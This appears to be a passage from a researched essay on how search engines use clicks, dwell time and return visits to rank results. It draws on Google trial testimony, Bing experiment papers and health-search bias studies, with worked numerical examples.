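| September 2023 | Lehman, under oath | Some later systems need much less user data, or none | To answer the government's questions |
| January 2025 | Nayak, on a call with Google's lawyers and an expert witness | Google avoids simply "predicting clicks" | To inform Google's case about remedies |

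Lehman was exaggerating in 2016, as he partly admitted by making an exception for "some basic stuff" in the same sentence. That basic stuff matters a lot. Nayak said that Google's traditional approach resembled BM25, the word-counting formula that beat the click-trained models on Baidu's data. Links and the words on a page are still basic ingredients of topicality. Lehman wanted his audience to be dissatisfied with what he called fake understanding because his talk was about replacing it with real understanding.

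When the government's lawyer asked Lehman about the logging talk, he pointed out that its audience was a team stuck at home early in the pandemic, doing work that was not very glamorous. That is another reason to discount the claim about the "main mechanism", but less reason to doubt the more specific statement on the same slide that RankBrain, RankEmbed and DeepRank all relied on logs. Lehman confirmed under oath that the leading machine-learning systems relied on logs at the time. He added that an important later system used no user data, but he didn't name it in open court.

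His claim that clicks teach Google about the world also became narrower in court. He gave the example of people who search for something about a cat and click results that contain "kitten" but not "cat". As with the "dvm" pages, the clicks include enough examples to reveal the pattern and the ratings don't. Google learns how people use words from these clicks, which is a different kind of fact about the world from whether a spider is dangerous. The clicks are evidence that the two words are related, but not that anything on the page is true.

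The "tenuous" remark comes from Google's *Ranking for Research*, in a list of known shortcomings of experiments on live traffic. Lehman complained that engineers need a lot of traffic to draw conclusions and that single examples are hard to interpret. This is consistent with his enthusiasm for learning from logs, because a weak signal can become reliable when there is enough of it. If clicks are independent and each favours the better of two pages 55% of the time, the better page will have a majority about 82% of the time after 100 clicks and more than 99.9% of the time after 1,000.

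But if an alarming title makes people choose the worse page 55% of the time, the engine will calculate after 1,000 clicks that the worse page is almost certainly better.

In 2025, Nayak said Google avoided "simply" predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and are a poor proxy for improving people's experience. In the same call, he described Navboost, which is a table of clicks, so he can't have meant that Google ignores them. His position is close to Lehman's January 2016 proposal to predict clicks and then correct the resulting problems. They differ mostly in emphasis, and Nayak had good reason to emphasise the corrections, because Google's lawyers were collecting examples of engineering that competitors might copy if they got the company's data.

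The notes of Nayak's and Kim's calls are neither sworn testimony nor word-for-word transcripts. The internal slides aren't entirely candid. In *Ranking for Research*, Lehman warned his audience that people often sued Google and that its emails were likely to end up in lawsuits. He told them not to discuss the use of clicks except with people who needed to know. Given that warning, a lack of references to clicks in Google's emails wouldn't be good evidence that clicks were unimportant.

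Google had said publicly that it used clicks to evaluate its search systems, but had tried to avoid confirming that it also used them for ranking. Lehman testified that Google did this to avoid encouraging people who wanted to manipulate the results. He also said that "pretty much everybody knows Google uses clicks in ranking", and that some colleagues wondered why the company was still being secretive about it. His statement about ranking is probably the safest in the record to rely on, because he made it under oath and it went against the company's public position.

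### Raters as a check on the logs

Google had a separate way to measure whether a ranking change improved results. When Lehman left, the main measure was IS4, the fourth version of a score called "information satisfaction". Paid raters, hired through an outside company, judged search results, and most proposed ranking changes were meant to raise the score.

Google also ran live experiments, in which some users got a changed version of the search engine and engineers watched what those users did. The results sometimes conflicted with the raters' judgments. Lehman thought the raters were probably the better guide and the experiments a useful addition.

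The government's lawyer cited Lehman's comparison of a million ratings with 100 billion clicks to suggest that ratings measured quality only imprecisely. Lehman replied that she had misread his slides, which compared ratings and clicks as sources for learning about language and the world. Clicks were clearly richer for that purpose, he said, but he still thought the raters' score was the best single number Google had for measuring the quality of results. A search engine can therefore learn mostly from clicks and still use raters to check the quality of its results.

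This check has some weaknesses. Google trained RankEmbed partly on raters' scores, so a good score from raters is less independent evidence for RankEmbed than for a system trained on clicks alone. Lehman also warned engineers against tricks that raise a score without making the search engine more useful. The raters' score also leaves things out. *Ranking for Research* lists 18 aspects of search quality, including relevance, freshness, popularity, authority and privacy, and notes that it is tough to capture everything in one metric. Accuracy isn't listed separately, though authority and page quality come close.

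Neither raters nor clicks cover the whole web. During Nayak's testimony, the judge asked whether user data helped Google decide which pages to keep in its index. Nayak said that Google wanted to keep pages that people had found useful, but that a great many pages had no recorded interactions. Google needs those pages for rare queries. If it had kept only the pages with clicks, people could never have clicked the others, and the missing clicks would have looked like a lack of demand.

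### Repairing a click signal

The earlier "currency conversion" example, in which a click signal reinforced Google's own ranking, comes from Nayak's call. The signal compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google showed it.

Dividing clicks by showings stops a page from gaining just because Google shows it more often, but it doesn't account for the possibility that people never look at a result Google shows. In the thousand-search example, the two equally useful pages appeared the same number of times, yet people clicked the first 27% of the time and the second 15%.

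The notes don't give the name or formula of the repaired signal, which took position into account. A simple way would be to divide each page's click rate by the usual rate for its position. If those usual rates are 27% and 15%, both pages score 1 and correctly tie.

The method can fail if the search engine is already good at ranking. Suppose 90% of people look at first place and 50% at second, as before, but the pages Google usually puts first get clicks from 40% of the people who look at them, while those it usually puts second get clicks from 20%. The usual click rates are then 36% for first place and 10% for second. Our two equally good pages now score 0.75 and 1.5, so the correction makes the lower one seem twice as good. Hager and colleagues found the same problem in two-tower models. Google could reduce it by estimating the effect of position from random swaps, but the record doesn't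 show whether it did.

### Repairing a false result

Nayak said the other repair followed reports that a Holocaust denier was the top result for the query "did the Holocaust occur". Google changed its systems so that reliable, high-quality results would appear first. Nayak gave no date and didn't name the signals that Google changed.

The notes contain no claim that clicks caused the result. Another plausible explanation is that deniers' pages matched the words of the query unusually well, since serious historians have little reason to write a page about whether the Holocaust occurred and deniers write about exactly that question. Clicks could have helped keep a denier's page at the top once it was there, particularly if it was one of only a few such pages, as in Germano and Sobbrio's "advantage of the fewer". But this is speculation, and nobody outside Google can check it without the log.

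In the currency case, the bias came from position, so engineers could keep using clicks and interpret them more carefully. That wouldn't be enough for the Holocaust query if the people who typed it really did prefer the denier's page, as with the venomous-spider page. To put a reliable page first, Google needed evidence of reliability that didn't depend on what those searchers chose.

Kim started Google's page quality team about 17 years before his 2025 call, when content farms were a serious problem. These companies paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. Google's quality score is based mostly on the web page itself, along with signals such as PageRank, which measures how many links separate a page from a known good source. Kim said the score depends largely on the site and usually stays the same across queries. A museum can therefore benefit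 from its reputation even on a question few people have asked, but a trusted site also gets credit for pages that are wrong.

Nayak said that for the query "Michael Jordan", a search engine should consider how diverse the results are. Some people want the basketball player and others, like the Cornell students, want the statistician, so varied results can serve both groups. The question about the Holocaust has one correct answer, so giving the top results to both sides would mislead people, even if their clicks were evenly divided.

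## Bing's measurements of dwell time and returning users

Microsoft's researchers published many of their internal views on clicks at conferences, whereas Google's became public mostly because of a lawsuit. They reported, for example, that a broken version of Bing scored better than the working one on two of Microsoft's main measures. Much of their work is about how to tell from a search engine's log whether a search went well.

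### The 30-second rule

Many researchers and engineers call a click "satisfied" if the person stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. Later papers usually trace this rule to *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005), by Steve Fox and colleagues at Microsoft. They put an add-on in the web browsers of 146 Microsoft employees for about six weeks. It recorded what the employees did when they searched, and prompted them to say whether they were satisfied with a result when they left it and with the search as a whole. The researchers could then compare behaviour with reported satisfaction, which ordinary search logs don't contain.

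The best models for single pages combined clicks, time and how people left the page, such as by going back to the results or closing the browser. The study is good evidence that dwell time is informative, but weaker evidence for relying on one cut-off alone. The cut-off probably caught on because it is easy to apply to a log. The participants worked for a software company and knew that the add-on would question them, so their reading times may not be typical.

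### Different pages need different times

Kim, Hassan, White and Zitouni (2014) argued in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* that no single dwell-time threshold can be right for every page. They found that the time needed for satisfaction depends on the page's topic, its length and how hard it is to read.

Their method went roughly as follows:

1. Take clicks that already have a label, satisfied or dissatisfied.
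2. Divide them into groups, for example by the topic or reading level of the page.
3. In each group, fit one curve to the dwell times of satisfied clicks and another to those of dissatisfied clicks.
4. For a new click, compare its dwell time with both curves for its group, and give the comparison to a model that predicts satisfaction.

If π is the share of clicks in a group that satisfy people, and f_S and f_D are the heights of the two curves at dwell time *t*, the comparison amounts to

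P(satisfied, given t) = π f_S(t) / [π f_S(t) + (1 − π) f_D(t)]

Take two groups in which half the clicks satisfy people. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Satisfied visits lasting about 20 seconds | Dissatisfied visits lasting about 20 seconds | Chance that a 20-second visit was satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact pages | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Long medical articles | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Both visits would count as failures under the 30-second rule, but the curves suggest that the visit to the contact page probably went well. Kim and colleagues reported significant improvements over models that used dwell time without dividing the pages into groups.

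The drawback is that every group needs enough labelled clicks to fit two curves. If the groups are too fine, the curves fit noise in the data, but merging them too far leaves the engine with something like a single threshold.

### Searches that the clock misreads

Suppose the woman with the spider wants to ask the museum about it. Each row below is a different way her search might go.

| What happens | What the log contains | The 30-second reading | Her own view |
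|---|---|---|---|
| She opens the contact page and finds the number at once | A click and a return after 8 seconds | Dissatisfied | Satisfied |
| The results page shows the number, and she dials it | A query with no click | No satisfied click | Satisfied |
| She hunts through a badly organised page for six minutes and gives up | A click and a return after 6 minutes | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |

Separate curves for contact pages should fix the first row but not the second, which has no dwell time to plot. Researchers call the second case good abandonment: the results page answered the question, so the person had no reason to click or try another query. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Li, Huffman and Tokuda, who worked at Google, judged that a significant share of abandoned queries were potentially of this kind, with a higher rate on phones than on computers.

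The word "potentially" matters because the researchers were judging from the queries whether a results page could have answered them. When someone doesn't click, a search engine can record whether they scrolled, how long the answer was on the screen and whether another query followed, but someone who gives up leaves much the same record as someone who is satisfied.

The third row is harder to fix than the first. If confusing pages have a recognisable length or reading level, the curves can reflect that long visits to them often leave readers dissatisfied. But a rambling article can have the same length and reading level as a well-written one, which a satisfied reader might well spend six minutes on.

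### The bug that raised queries and revenue

A single click doesn't show whether a user was satisfied, and totals across many searches can also be unreliable. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals based on such totals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explained why neither works as a test of a new version of the engine.

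Bing, like Google, runs live experiments that randomly assign users to the old or the changed engine. In one experiment, a bug caused Bing to show very poor results, but distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, which counted as a large success under the company's two goals.

People searched more because their first search had failed. They also clicked more on advertisements, which looked better beside bad results. Revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30 divided by 1.10), so the extra money can't have come only from the extra queries. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

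The choice of measure matters because engineers don't usually know in advance which changes are good. At Microsoft, only about a third of the ideas that teams tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. A company therefore relies on experiments to choose between ideas, and if it uses the wrong measure, it will keep choosing badly while its figures improve.

### Splitting up the query count

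To see where the measure had gone wrong, the researchers split the number of distinct queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × (sessions / user) × (distinct queries / session)

A session starts with a query and ends when the person has done nothing on the search engine for 30 minutes. "Distinct" means that someone who repeats a query within 30 minutes counts once.

With invented numbers, the bug might work out like this:

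| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| With the bug, at first | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| After people start searching elsewhere | 1,000 | 9 | 2.2 | 19,800 |
| After some leave altogether | 950 | 9 | 2.2 | 18,810 |

A short experiment would cover only the first two rows and show growth of 10%. The harm appears in the last two rows, and by then the company may have released the change to everyone.

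The number of users isn't useful for judging an experiment, because the engineers decide how many people go into each group. Fewer queries per session are generally better, since people want to finish quickly. But the number also falls when people give up, so the engineers should reduce it only if searchers still complete their tasks. Satisfied people should come back more often, so Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of Bing's overall test of a change.

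They give no figure for sessions per user in their account of the bug, so readers can't check whether this measure would have revealed it. They also assume, as they acknowledge, that better searches will eventually bring in more users. The experiment can't test this because it fixes the number of users in advance.

The book chapter *Introduction and Motivation* describes how Bing later weighed revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience. In its example, revenue rose dramatically while those measures did not get significantly worse. A rise in revenue is therefore not by itself evidence of harm, although the bug shows that it isn't evidence of improvement either.

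### A measure that hardly moves

Sessions per user is a difficult metric because very few changes affect it. According to Kohavi's slides, *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, the effect in most Bing experiments is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.25%. A 2% gain would be about eight standard deviations from the average, so the team looks for a mistake before accepting the result. Kohavi cites Twyman's law, a saying among statisticians that any figure that looks interesting is usually wrong.

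Detecting small effects requires very large experiments. Suppose the standard deviation of sessions per person equals the average. By the usual formula, engineers who want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect need about 1,600 people in each group if the change is 10%, but about 2.5 million if it is 0.25%. They can therefore detect a bug's effect on queries almost immediately but might never detect its effect on loyalty. Running the experiment for longer doesn't necessarily help. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key measures, the percentage margin of error did not shrink over time.

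The 30-minute limit also causes problems. If a user fails to find an answer and tries again 40 minutes later, the log records two sessions, so her failed search improves the measure. If she tries again after 20 minutes, the log records one session with more queries, which counts against the engine.

Sessions per user is still a much better metric than queries per user, at least where people choose their search engine instead of keeping their phone's default.

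### An argument about query growth at Google

In 2019, Google's managers disagreed over much the same issue. On 5 February, Jerry Dischler of the advertising group declared an internal emergency in an email that became a trial exhibit, *Search revenue code yellow* (2019). Google's searches were growing more slowly than forecast. According to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), Google moved engineers from its search and Chrome browser teams to find out why, and the emergency lasted seven weeks.

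Ben Gomes, then head of search, discussed the pressure with two colleagues in the email thread *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, 2019). One company target was to increase commercial queries, such as searches for things to buy, by 2% that year. Shashi Thakur, who led much of the engineering for search, compared Google to a shopping mall in which each store is a task, each product a shopper looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an advertisement. The search team wanted people to use Google often but finish each task quickly, which could mean making fewer queries.

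In the Bing paper's terms, Thakur wanted more sessions per user and fewer queries per session. He expected this to increase total queries eventually, though it might reduce them in the short term. Nick Fox, the head of product for search, suggested excluding from the count any changes that made searching more efficient. Thakur replied that it was the same product and the same user.

Gomes's own objection in the thread was narrower. He thought aspiring to more queries and more users was good, but said that search was "getting too close to the money". He was willing for his team to investigate a loss of queries, but not a loss of revenue, and worried that growth was becoming the only thing they thought about. In a draft email in March, also a trial exhibit, he criticized the query count itself, writing that Google could easily raise it for a while in ways that hurt users, such as turning off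 spelling correction. Like the Bing bug, this would increase queries by making search worse, but it would be deliberate.

At the trial in 2023, Gomes testified that he had never liked pure query counts as a measure of growth, because some changes that are good for users also reduce queries. He also played down the February email, which he had written at six in the morning in a moment of frustration, and said that the advertising team cared about the long term too.

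The pressure continued after the emergency. In May, Dischler told colleagues in *Important SQV Update* (2019) that queries were still short of what the company needed, and asked for quick changes known to increase them. The emails are good evidence that some of Google's managers treated the query count as a target and that others saw why this was risky, but they are not evidence that Google made its results worse to meet it.

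### How long people stay away

Measuring sessions per user takes weeks. Georges Dupret and Mounia Lalmas of Yahoo proposed a related measure in *Absence Time and User Engagement* (2013): the time between the end of one visit and the start of the next. If people find a service useful, they should return sooner.

They tested this on a website where people ask and answer questions, comparing users who got six different methods of ranking past answers. Some users hadn't come back by the time the study ended, so the researchers couldn't simply average the gaps. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. A common form of it models the rate at which absent people return:

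h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the usual rate of return after an absence of length *t*, *x* describes the last visit, and β is the strength of that visit's effect on the rate of return. Someone who hasn't returned after ten days is still included, as a person whose absence lasted at least ten days.

For example, suppose 10% of absent users return each day under one ranking and 11% under another. After a week, 52% of the first group and 56% of the second have returned. Small differences in the daily rate accumulate, and an engineer can see them without waiting for a month of sessions.

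Dupret and Lalmas also used absence time to interpret behaviour within a visit. People who made their first click quickly tended to return sooner, which suggests that they had found what they wanted. Clicking many results suggested a poor experience, although counting every click as a success would have given those visits the highest scores.

These links may partly reflect who the users are. Someone who uses a site every day knows how to search it, so they will probably click quickly, and they would return the next day anyway. Random assignment avoids this problem when engineers compare two rankings, but not when they compare quick clickers with slow ones.

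A more basic problem with absence time is that people may stay away because the last answer was so good that they have nothing left to ask. In the data, their absence looks the same as that of people who have given up on the service.

### Returning against one's better judgment

All these measures assume that people come back to things that are good for them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan examine what happens when this assumption fails. They consider a platform that wants to make its users better off but can observe only their behavior.

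In the model, people have two ways of choosing. They can choose impulsively, taking the next item if it is tempting, or reflectively, weighing the item's worth against other uses of their time. They decide reflectively whether to open the platform, but once they are there, impulse can keep them going when they would have stopped on reflection.

In a simplified version, suppose a person opens a site for something worth 5 points to her on reflection. After each item, there is a chance *p* that impulse makes her look at another, and each extra item wastes time worth 1 point to her. On average she looks at *p*/(1 − *p*) extra items.

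| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Extra items per visit | Value of the visit on reflection | Does she come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | No |

As the site gets more tempting, her visits get longer and less valuable. Someone watching the log would see steady progress until she suddenly stopped coming. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same pattern in the full model, where changes raise engagement until people go "cold turkey".

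In this table, return visits are a better measure than visit length because they at least reflect the damage in the last row. But they change only after the damage is done, and they stay the same while the value of a visit falls from 4 to 1, because they show only whether a visit is worth making. They would be an even worse measure if people also opened the site on impulse, as many people find they do with their phones.

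Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *System-2 Recommenders*. They assume that tempting content brings people back for a short time, while useful content has a lasting effect on how often they return. If so, a platform could separate the two by looking at returns over different lengths of time. But this method depends heavily on the assumption, and a lasting habit would produce the same pattern of returns as lasting usefulness.

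In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement and welfare rise together if the platform improves by offering more of what people value on reflection. Search probably has an advantage over an entertainment feed, because people usually arrive with a question and leave when they have an answer. Search engine operators should worry about answers that raise more questions, like the one that sent the woman back to look up spider bites.

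### When a better ranking gives less feedback

People don't need to be impulsive for the log to mislead. Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, imagines a searcher who makes no mistakes at all. She knows that the engine ranks results by an imperfect estimate of their relevance. Inspecting a result reveals how relevant it really is, but costs her time. She can stop whenever she likes and take the best thing she has found, or fall back on something outside the list, such as asking a friend. If she has inspected τ results at a cost of *c* each, and the best option has value *M*, she ends up with

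U = M − τc

She also learns about the rest of the page from each result she inspects, because a poor first result suggests that the others are poor too. Ma proves that her best policy is what he calls a standout rule, which is to stop when her best option is far enough above her current estimate of the page's quality. The required gap depends on how far down the page she is.

Suppose she expects a quality of 5 out of 10, her friend's advice is worth 4, and she will stop after the first result if the gap is at least 1. For simplicity, her new estimate of the page is halfway between 5 and whatever she finds.

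| Relevance of first result | Best option | New estimate of the page | Gap | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 (the result) | 7 | 2 | Stops, satisfied |
| 5 | 5 (the result) | 5 | 0 | Looks at the next result |
| 0 | 4 (her friend) | 2.5 | 1.5 | Stops, disappointed |

An excellent result and a useless one both lead the searcher to stop, while a mediocre one keeps her searching. In the cascade-type models mentioned earlier, a better result always makes stopping more likely. Ma adds that a searcher who trusts the engine enough may also stop early because she decided to look only at the first result before she saw it. One-click searches, which are very common, therefore come from satisfied people, disappointed people and people who were never going to look further.

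The model also implies that the log contains less information about lower results as the ranker improves. When better pages come first, more people stop at the first result, and they have more reason to trust it without checking the others. If 400 of every 1,000 searchers inspect the second result under an old ranker, and only 100 do under a better one, the margin of error in the engine's estimate of that result's quality doubles. It may then take much longer to detect that a page lower down deserves to move up.

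In Ma's model, observations are missing because the engine succeeds, and to replace them it would have to show some results out of order or pay raters. Hager and colleagues found a different problem in two-tower models, where a new model misinterpreted clicks because it lacked some of the information the old ranker had.

Ma also suggests training rankers on how far down the results people read, because going on to the third result implies that the first two weren't good enough. He reports that on Baidu's public log, rankers trained this way matched the raters' judgments more closely than comparable models trained on clicks. This is encouraging because the position corrections achieved little on the same data, but many of the pages Baidu's raters graded ranked far below anything the searchers saw.

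In the model, searchers learn everything about a result by inspecting it, but real searchers read a title and snippet first and can misjudge a page even after reading it. Ma argues that a later event, such as a purchase or a booking, can separate satisfied people from disappointed ones. This works for a hotel search, but someone with a question about a spider has nothing to buy. The nearest substitute Ma mentions is a long visit to a page, and dwell time is hard to interpret.

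### Training a search engine on returning users

Bing used sessions per user to judge changes that engineers had already made. *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that learns directly from returning users to rank search results on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Return visits have also become a criterion for judging chatbots.

Kuaishou already had models that predict separate reactions to each video, such as the chance of a click or of a long viewing. SaFRO learns how much weight to give each prediction for a particular person and query. If sₙⱼ is the predicted score of video *n* on reaction *j*, the video's total is

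score = Σ wⱼ log(1 + sₙⱼ)

The weights wⱼ add up to 1, and each has an upper and lower limit so that no single reaction can take over.

To choose the weights, the system compares several settings for the same query and favours those that earn an above-average reward. Part of that reward still comes from ordinary engagement. The new part is a satisfaction score:

r = (1 − reformulated) × [α e^(−g/T) + (1 − α) × returned]

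- **reformulated** is 1 if the person follows up with a related query, and 0 otherwise.
- **g** is the time until the person's next query, divided by a typical gap for that person.
- **returned** is 1 if the person comes back the next day, and 0 otherwise.
- **α** sets the balance between the two kinds of return, and **T** sets how quickly the reward fades.

The formula combines two ideas from the Bing and Yahoo work. It counts repeated attempts at the same search as failure, so a bug like Bing's should lower the score, and it counts a quick return as success, as absence time does. Dividing by each person's usual gap between visits corrects for heavy users, who would have returned quickly anyway.

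Take someone whose usual gap is ten hours, and set α to 0.5 and T to 1. These settings are only for illustration.

| What the person does next | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|
| Searches for something else after 5 hours and returns the next day | 0.80 |
| Searches for something else after 20 hours, the next day | 0.57 |
| Rewords the query after a minute | 0 |
| Gets a complete answer and needs nothing for three days | Almost 0 |

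The problem is in the last two rows, where a failed search and a completely successful one get nearly the same score because the formula treats not needing the service as dissatisfaction. This may do little harm on a video platform, where people can always find something else to watch, but it would make less sense for a search engine that people use when they have a question.

Zhou and colleagues support their choice of signals by showing that retained users reword fewer queries and have shorter gaps. The second finding follows partly from how retention is defined, since people who return the next day tend to have short gaps. They also report that SaFRO improved long-term retention in live tests on Kuaishou. This is evidence that the system achieves its aim, but no one asked users whether they were glad they had returned.

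If the woman with the spider used such a system, the software might treat her search for "cellar spider bite" the next evening as a rewording of her first query and give the first results zero. If it didn't link the two searches, it would count her as a returning user and give the page that frightened her about 0.55.

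## Health searches: clicks compared with medical fact

Dwell times and return visits can't show whether a searcher found a true answer. Medical questions allow a better test, because doctors and clinical trials can supply answers independent of the search log. Ryen White and his colleagues at Microsoft compared such answers with the results a search engine showed people and the results they clicked.

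### Yes-or-no questions

In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search*, White (2013) studied yes-or-no health questions, taking the consensus of physicians as the truth. He asked people about their past searches, had human judges label the search engine's captions and results, and examined people's behaviour in the engine's logs. Searchers favoured positive information over negative more than the physicians' answers justified. The engine also strongly favoured one answer, usually the positive one, whether or not it was true.

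The comparison with the physicians matters because a lean towards yes isn't always a mistake. If yes is the true answer to a share *p* of the questions, and results say yes with probability *q* whatever the truth, then

share of correct results = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| Questions whose true answer is yes | Results that say yes | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
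| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |

When the true answers are evenly divided, the lean doesn't change the overall accuracy, but it changes who gets the wrong answer. In the second row, results are right for 80% of the questions whose answer is yes and 20% of those whose answer is no. Most of the wrong answers therefore go to people asking about a treatment that doesn't work or a symptom that is harmless.

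Horvitz, Awadallah and White (2016) mention a study of their own in the patent application *Compensating for Bias in Search Results*. People searching for answers to diagnostic questions got the correct one only about half the time, which is roughly what guessing would achieve if the questions were yes-or-no.

### Beliefs that people bring with them

Some searchers may click on a page in favour of a treatment because they already believe it works. In *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, White and Horvitz asked participants before, during and after a search whether a treatment worked. This is more reliable than a survey about past searches, since people may misremember what they thought before they read anything. For the medical facts, they relied on Cochrane, an organisation that reviews and combines the results of clinical trials. They found that people's earlier beliefs still influenced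 what they thought at the end.

White's follow-up, *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, used a balanced set of questions, such as whether congestive heart failure is a heart attack. Searching changed people's beliefs only slightly. This result gives some support to Germano and Sobbrio's assumption that searchers value a site for agreeing with their hunch.

Suppose 1,000 people search for a treatment and see two equally prominent pages, one saying that it works and the other saying that it doesn't. If 70% of people already believe that it works, and 80% of each group click the page they agree with while the rest click the other, the favourable page gets 620 clicks and the unfavourable one gets 380. A preference model trained on these clicks will rate the favourable page as better, whether or not the treatment works.

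*Belief Dynamics in Web Search* warns that such choices by many searchers can together skew the rankings an engine learns. The choices can also improve the rankings if most people's beliefs are right.

### Captions that name a serious illness

In *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search*, White and Horvitz (2013) studied whether people searching for symptoms preferred results whose captions mentioned a serious illness. A caption is the title, snippet and web address that the engine shows for a page. When someone searched Bing for "chest pain", the first caption said that doctors generally consider it a medical emergency. The second, from the Mayo Clinic, named no illness, and the third listed heart attack, aortic dissection and collapsed lung among the causes.

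White and Horvitz used Bing's American logs from 17 April to 11 June 2012, which contained 189,346 searches for 60 symptoms and their synonyms. For a random 1% of users, Bing had also recorded mouse movements over 25 days. The researchers treated a cursor that stayed on a caption for 1 to 30 seconds as a sign that the person had read it. They sampled these hovers equally from all ten positions on the page, so that alarming captions couldn't do better just by being near the top.

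| What the caption named | Hovers | Average total time on the caption | Hovers followed by a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious illness only | 443 | 9.1 seconds | 28.5% |
| Serious illness and harmless explanation | 321 | 4.3 seconds | 24.1% |
| Harmless explanation only | 348 | 5.9 seconds | 9.4% |
| Neither | 1,018 | 4.8 seconds | 10.6% |

Captions that named a serious illness got more than two and a half times as many clicks, whether or not they also offered a harmless explanation. A harmless explanation alone made almost no difference.

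The cursor doesn't always show where someone is looking, and these captions may have differed in other ways, so White and Horvitz also tested ordinary clicks. They looked for click inversions, where a result gets more clicks than the one directly above it. They found 2,278 and matched them as closely as they could with pairs in which the upper result got more clicks. When only one caption in a pair had a certain feature, they counted how often it was the lower one.

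| Feature in only one of the two captions | In the lower caption, inverted pairs | In the lower caption, ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any serious illness | 59% | 49% |
| "Cancer" | 62% | 29% |
| "Severe" or a similar word | 62% | 42% |
| "Mild" or a similar word | 20% | 67% |
| Any harmless explanation | 52% | 48% |
| WebMD, a health site for the public | 73% | 49% |
| MedlinePlus, a more technical source | 35% | 63% |

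All these differences are statistically significant except the one for harmless explanations. Calculated from the counts behind the first row, the odds of an inversion were about 1.5 times as high when the serious illness was in the lower caption as when it was in the upper one. For "cancer" they were about four times as high, but that figure is based on only 106 pairs.

Relevance can't explain most of the inversions. Trained judges found the lower result more relevant in 29% of inverted pairs, the upper one more relevant in 28%, and no difference in the rest. But the judges graded relevance rather than medical accuracy, and a page listing rare cancers can be relevant to "headache" while giving a false idea of what usually causes one.

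The inversion test also has a weakness, because it examines features one at a time. If WebMD's captions named serious illnesses more often than other captions did, some of the apparent effect of naming an illness could come from users recognizing the brand. White and Horvitz also tested 32 features, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. However, the two tests agree, and several of the effects are too strong to be explained by chance. A search engine could remove most of the remaining doubt by randomly varying the captions and keeping everything else the same.

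### Fear or prudence?

Not all of these clicks show susceptibility. Suppose a woman's chest pain has a 60% chance of being indigestion and a 2% chance of being a heart attack, and that overlooking a heart attack would be 1,000 times as bad as overlooking indigestion. The expected harm from overlooking the heart attack is then about 33 times as great (0.02 × 1,000 against 0.6 × 1), so she is right to read the heart attack page first, even though she probably has indigestion.

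So the same click can come from an anxious person fixated on the word "cancer" or from a sensible one who wants to rule it out. White and Horvitz acknowledge that people's reasons can't be determined from logs, and suggest asking searchers as they search, much as Fox and colleagues did with their browser add-on.

Even sensible clicks can mislead later searchers about how common an illness is. In an earlier survey by White and Horvitz, about a quarter of searchers said they had taken the order of results for a symptom as a ranking of how likely each disease was. If people click the heart attack page because a heart attack would be dangerous to miss, and the engine moves that page up, some later searchers will conclude that a heart attack is the most likely cause.

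The pages behind alarming captions may add to the worry. Of those pages, 44% mentioned a serious illness before a harmless one, compared with 19% of the pages behind other captions. The same researchers had also found earlier that people went on to search for a serious illness about 70% of the time after reading a page that mentioned the serious illness first, and about 30% of the time after reading one that mentioned it second.

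White and Horvitz multiply 44% by 70% and conclude that more than 30% of clicks on alarming captions lead to this kind of escalation. That leaves out people who escalate after reading a page that puts the harmless explanation first. Including them, and assuming the earlier rates still apply, gives about 48% for alarming captions and 38% for the others. The 10-percentage-point gap is a better guide to what the captions might add, because many people would have gone on to search for a serious illness anyway.

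### Did clicks push the alarming pages up?

On Bing's results pages, captions that named a serious illness were concentrated near the top. (White and Horvitz give both 40% and 57% as the share of results pages with at least one such caption, and don't explain the difference.) On average, eight of the top ten webpages mentioned a serious illness somewhere in their text, but these webpages appeared about equally often at every position. The wording of links to the webpages mentioned serious illnesses only slightly more often towards the top, and the same was true of harmless explanations.

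If neither the text nor the links explain why alarming captions rank so high, clicks are an obvious candidate. White and Horvitz suspect that people often clicked these captions and that Bing learned to rank the results higher. They couldn't check this directly because they had no access to the weights Bing's ranking system used.

Their reasoning is plausible, but the way engines write snippets could produce some of the same pattern without any clicks. An engine often builds a snippet from the passage that best matches the query. A page with a short list of causes beside the words "chest pain" may match the query well enough to rank highly, and also get a caption that lists diseases. But this should also move harmless explanations towards the top, and their captions varied little with position.

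White and Horvitz have good evidence that alarming captions attract clicks, but they infer from a single snapshot that those clicks raise a page's ranking. To demonstrate the feedback loop convincingly, researchers would have to follow pages over time and see a page gain clicks because of an alarming caption, rise in the rankings because of those clicks, and then gain still more.

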